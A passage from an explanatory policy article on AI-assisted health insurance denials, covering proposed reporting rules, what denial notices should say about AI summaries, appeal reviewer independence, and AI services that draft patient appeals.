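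CMS (2026) has proposed a further rule that would require insurers to publish counts, the number of denials upheld on appeal, and appeal results for urgent requests. Anyone could then calculate the share of an insurer's denials that patients appeal. Insurers would also publish figures on drugs, starting in 2028. The rule was still a proposal in late September, and the published figures would not show which decisions involved AI.

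A bill in Congress would go further by making Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny through technology such as AI. But a plan whose physicians sign every denial might report that AI denied nothing. It would be more useful to ask how many denials were made by a reviewer who had seen an AI-drafted brief. Washington State comes close by asking about denials that AI aided.

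Regulators could also require insurers to publish their catch rates. Insurers would then have a reason to seed easy errors, so the regulator would need to supply the same test cases to all of them. That would take some work, because each insurer's software and policies differ.

More detailed figures can lead states to change their rules. In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers submit prior authorization data by type of service, including the number of requests. KFF reports that the state then banned prior authorization for a range of in-network services, including physical therapy, which had many requests and a high approval rate. But a state can set such rules only for plans it regulates, and private employers' self-funded plans publish no prior authorization figures.

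### What the notice should say

Members of employer plans do have rights to information about their own denials under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR. A plan must tell the member the specific reasons for a denial, the plan provisions behind it, and what missing information would support the claim. If the plan relied on an internal guideline, it must supply the text or offer a free copy. If it denied the claim on medical grounds, it must also explain how the clinical judgement applies to the patient, or offer to do so.

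Insurers covered by CMS-0057-F must also give a specific reason for a denial, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization API*. "Not medically necessary" would be a poor reason because it doesn't tell the clinic what to respond to.

These rules don't require the notice to mention AI. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell clinicians when they have used AI, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients. An announcement to all members, as in Utah, doesn't help someone work out what went wrong in her own case.

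A useful notice would explain what the AI did with this request and what it could not read. For the Nevada patient whose pain scores were on an unread page, it might include:

*An AI system summarised your records for the physician who made this decision. It found no evidence that your January injection reduced your pain by at least half for three months. It could not read page 11, a handwritten physiotherapy note. Dated pain scores showing this relief would meet the requirement.*

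The clinic could spot the mistake in a minute, so an insurer that had to send this letter would probably have someone read page 11 first.

Denial letters should include a short explanation of how AI was used, and the patient can get the details from the brief itself. Insurers could object that mentioning AI will make patients distrust correct denials, and that the letters are already hard to read. Both concerns have some force, but they don't justify leaving the explanation out.

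Employer plans must give a patient who appeals free copies of all documents "relevant" to her claim. A brief that the reviewer read before deciding is relevant in the ordinary sense, but the rules have their own definition of the word. An insurer may also argue that its software is confidential. Confidentiality is a reason to withhold the source code, but a brief consists mostly of statements about the patient's own health.

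The rules already require a plan to identify any medical expert whose advice it obtained, even if it did not rely on that advice. This would be a good model for disclosing the use of software, because a plan could not then withhold the brief by claiming that the physician had ignored it.

### Who decides the appeal, and who writes it

Employer plans must assign an appeal to a reviewer who did not make the first decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer may not defer to the denial. If the case depends on medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a health professional who was not involved in the first decision.

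These are strong protections against a colleague's influence, but the plan can still give her the same brief, with the same page missing. She should therefore see the brief only after she has read the record and the patient's letter and entered a provisional answer, as in the first review. She can't be completely blind to the first decision, because she knows there was a denial and the patient's letter will probably quote the reasons.

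AI increasingly helps write appeal letters. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes two services. Claimable charges $50 per case and handles appeals for 28 conditions and 90 treatments. To prevent invented statements, it restricts its model to a selected library of medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, writes letters for free and sends copies to state insurance regulators, who might notice if many patients report the same kind of denial.

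Claimable reports that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed. This is the company's own figure, and its users may have stronger cases than most, so it does not show how much its appeal letters help. Claimable also sends some appeals to executives, politicians and journalists, whose attention could matter more than the wording.

These services could help many people appeal who would otherwise give up. If AI raised the appeal rate in the earlier example from 11.5% to 30%, and all the wrongly refused patients who appealed won, 378 of the 1,260 wrongful denials would be reversed instead of 145. But a persuasive letter can't replace missing evidence. In the Nevada case, an appeal with a readable copy of page 11 should succeed even if the letter is one line long, while five pages of legal argument might fail without that copy.

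The services have their own commercial interests. Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal on behalf of patients, and a drugmaker gains a sale when an insurer agrees to pay for its product. The patient usually gains too, but such funding will favour appeals for expensive branded drugs over appeals for another week in a nursing facility.

As appeals become easier to file, overturn rates will also become harder to compare over time. If people with weaker cases start to appeal, the overturn rate could fall even though the insurer's reviewers have not improved. If insurers use AI to answer the extra appeals, they will need to check those decisions with seeded cases and blind second reviews too.
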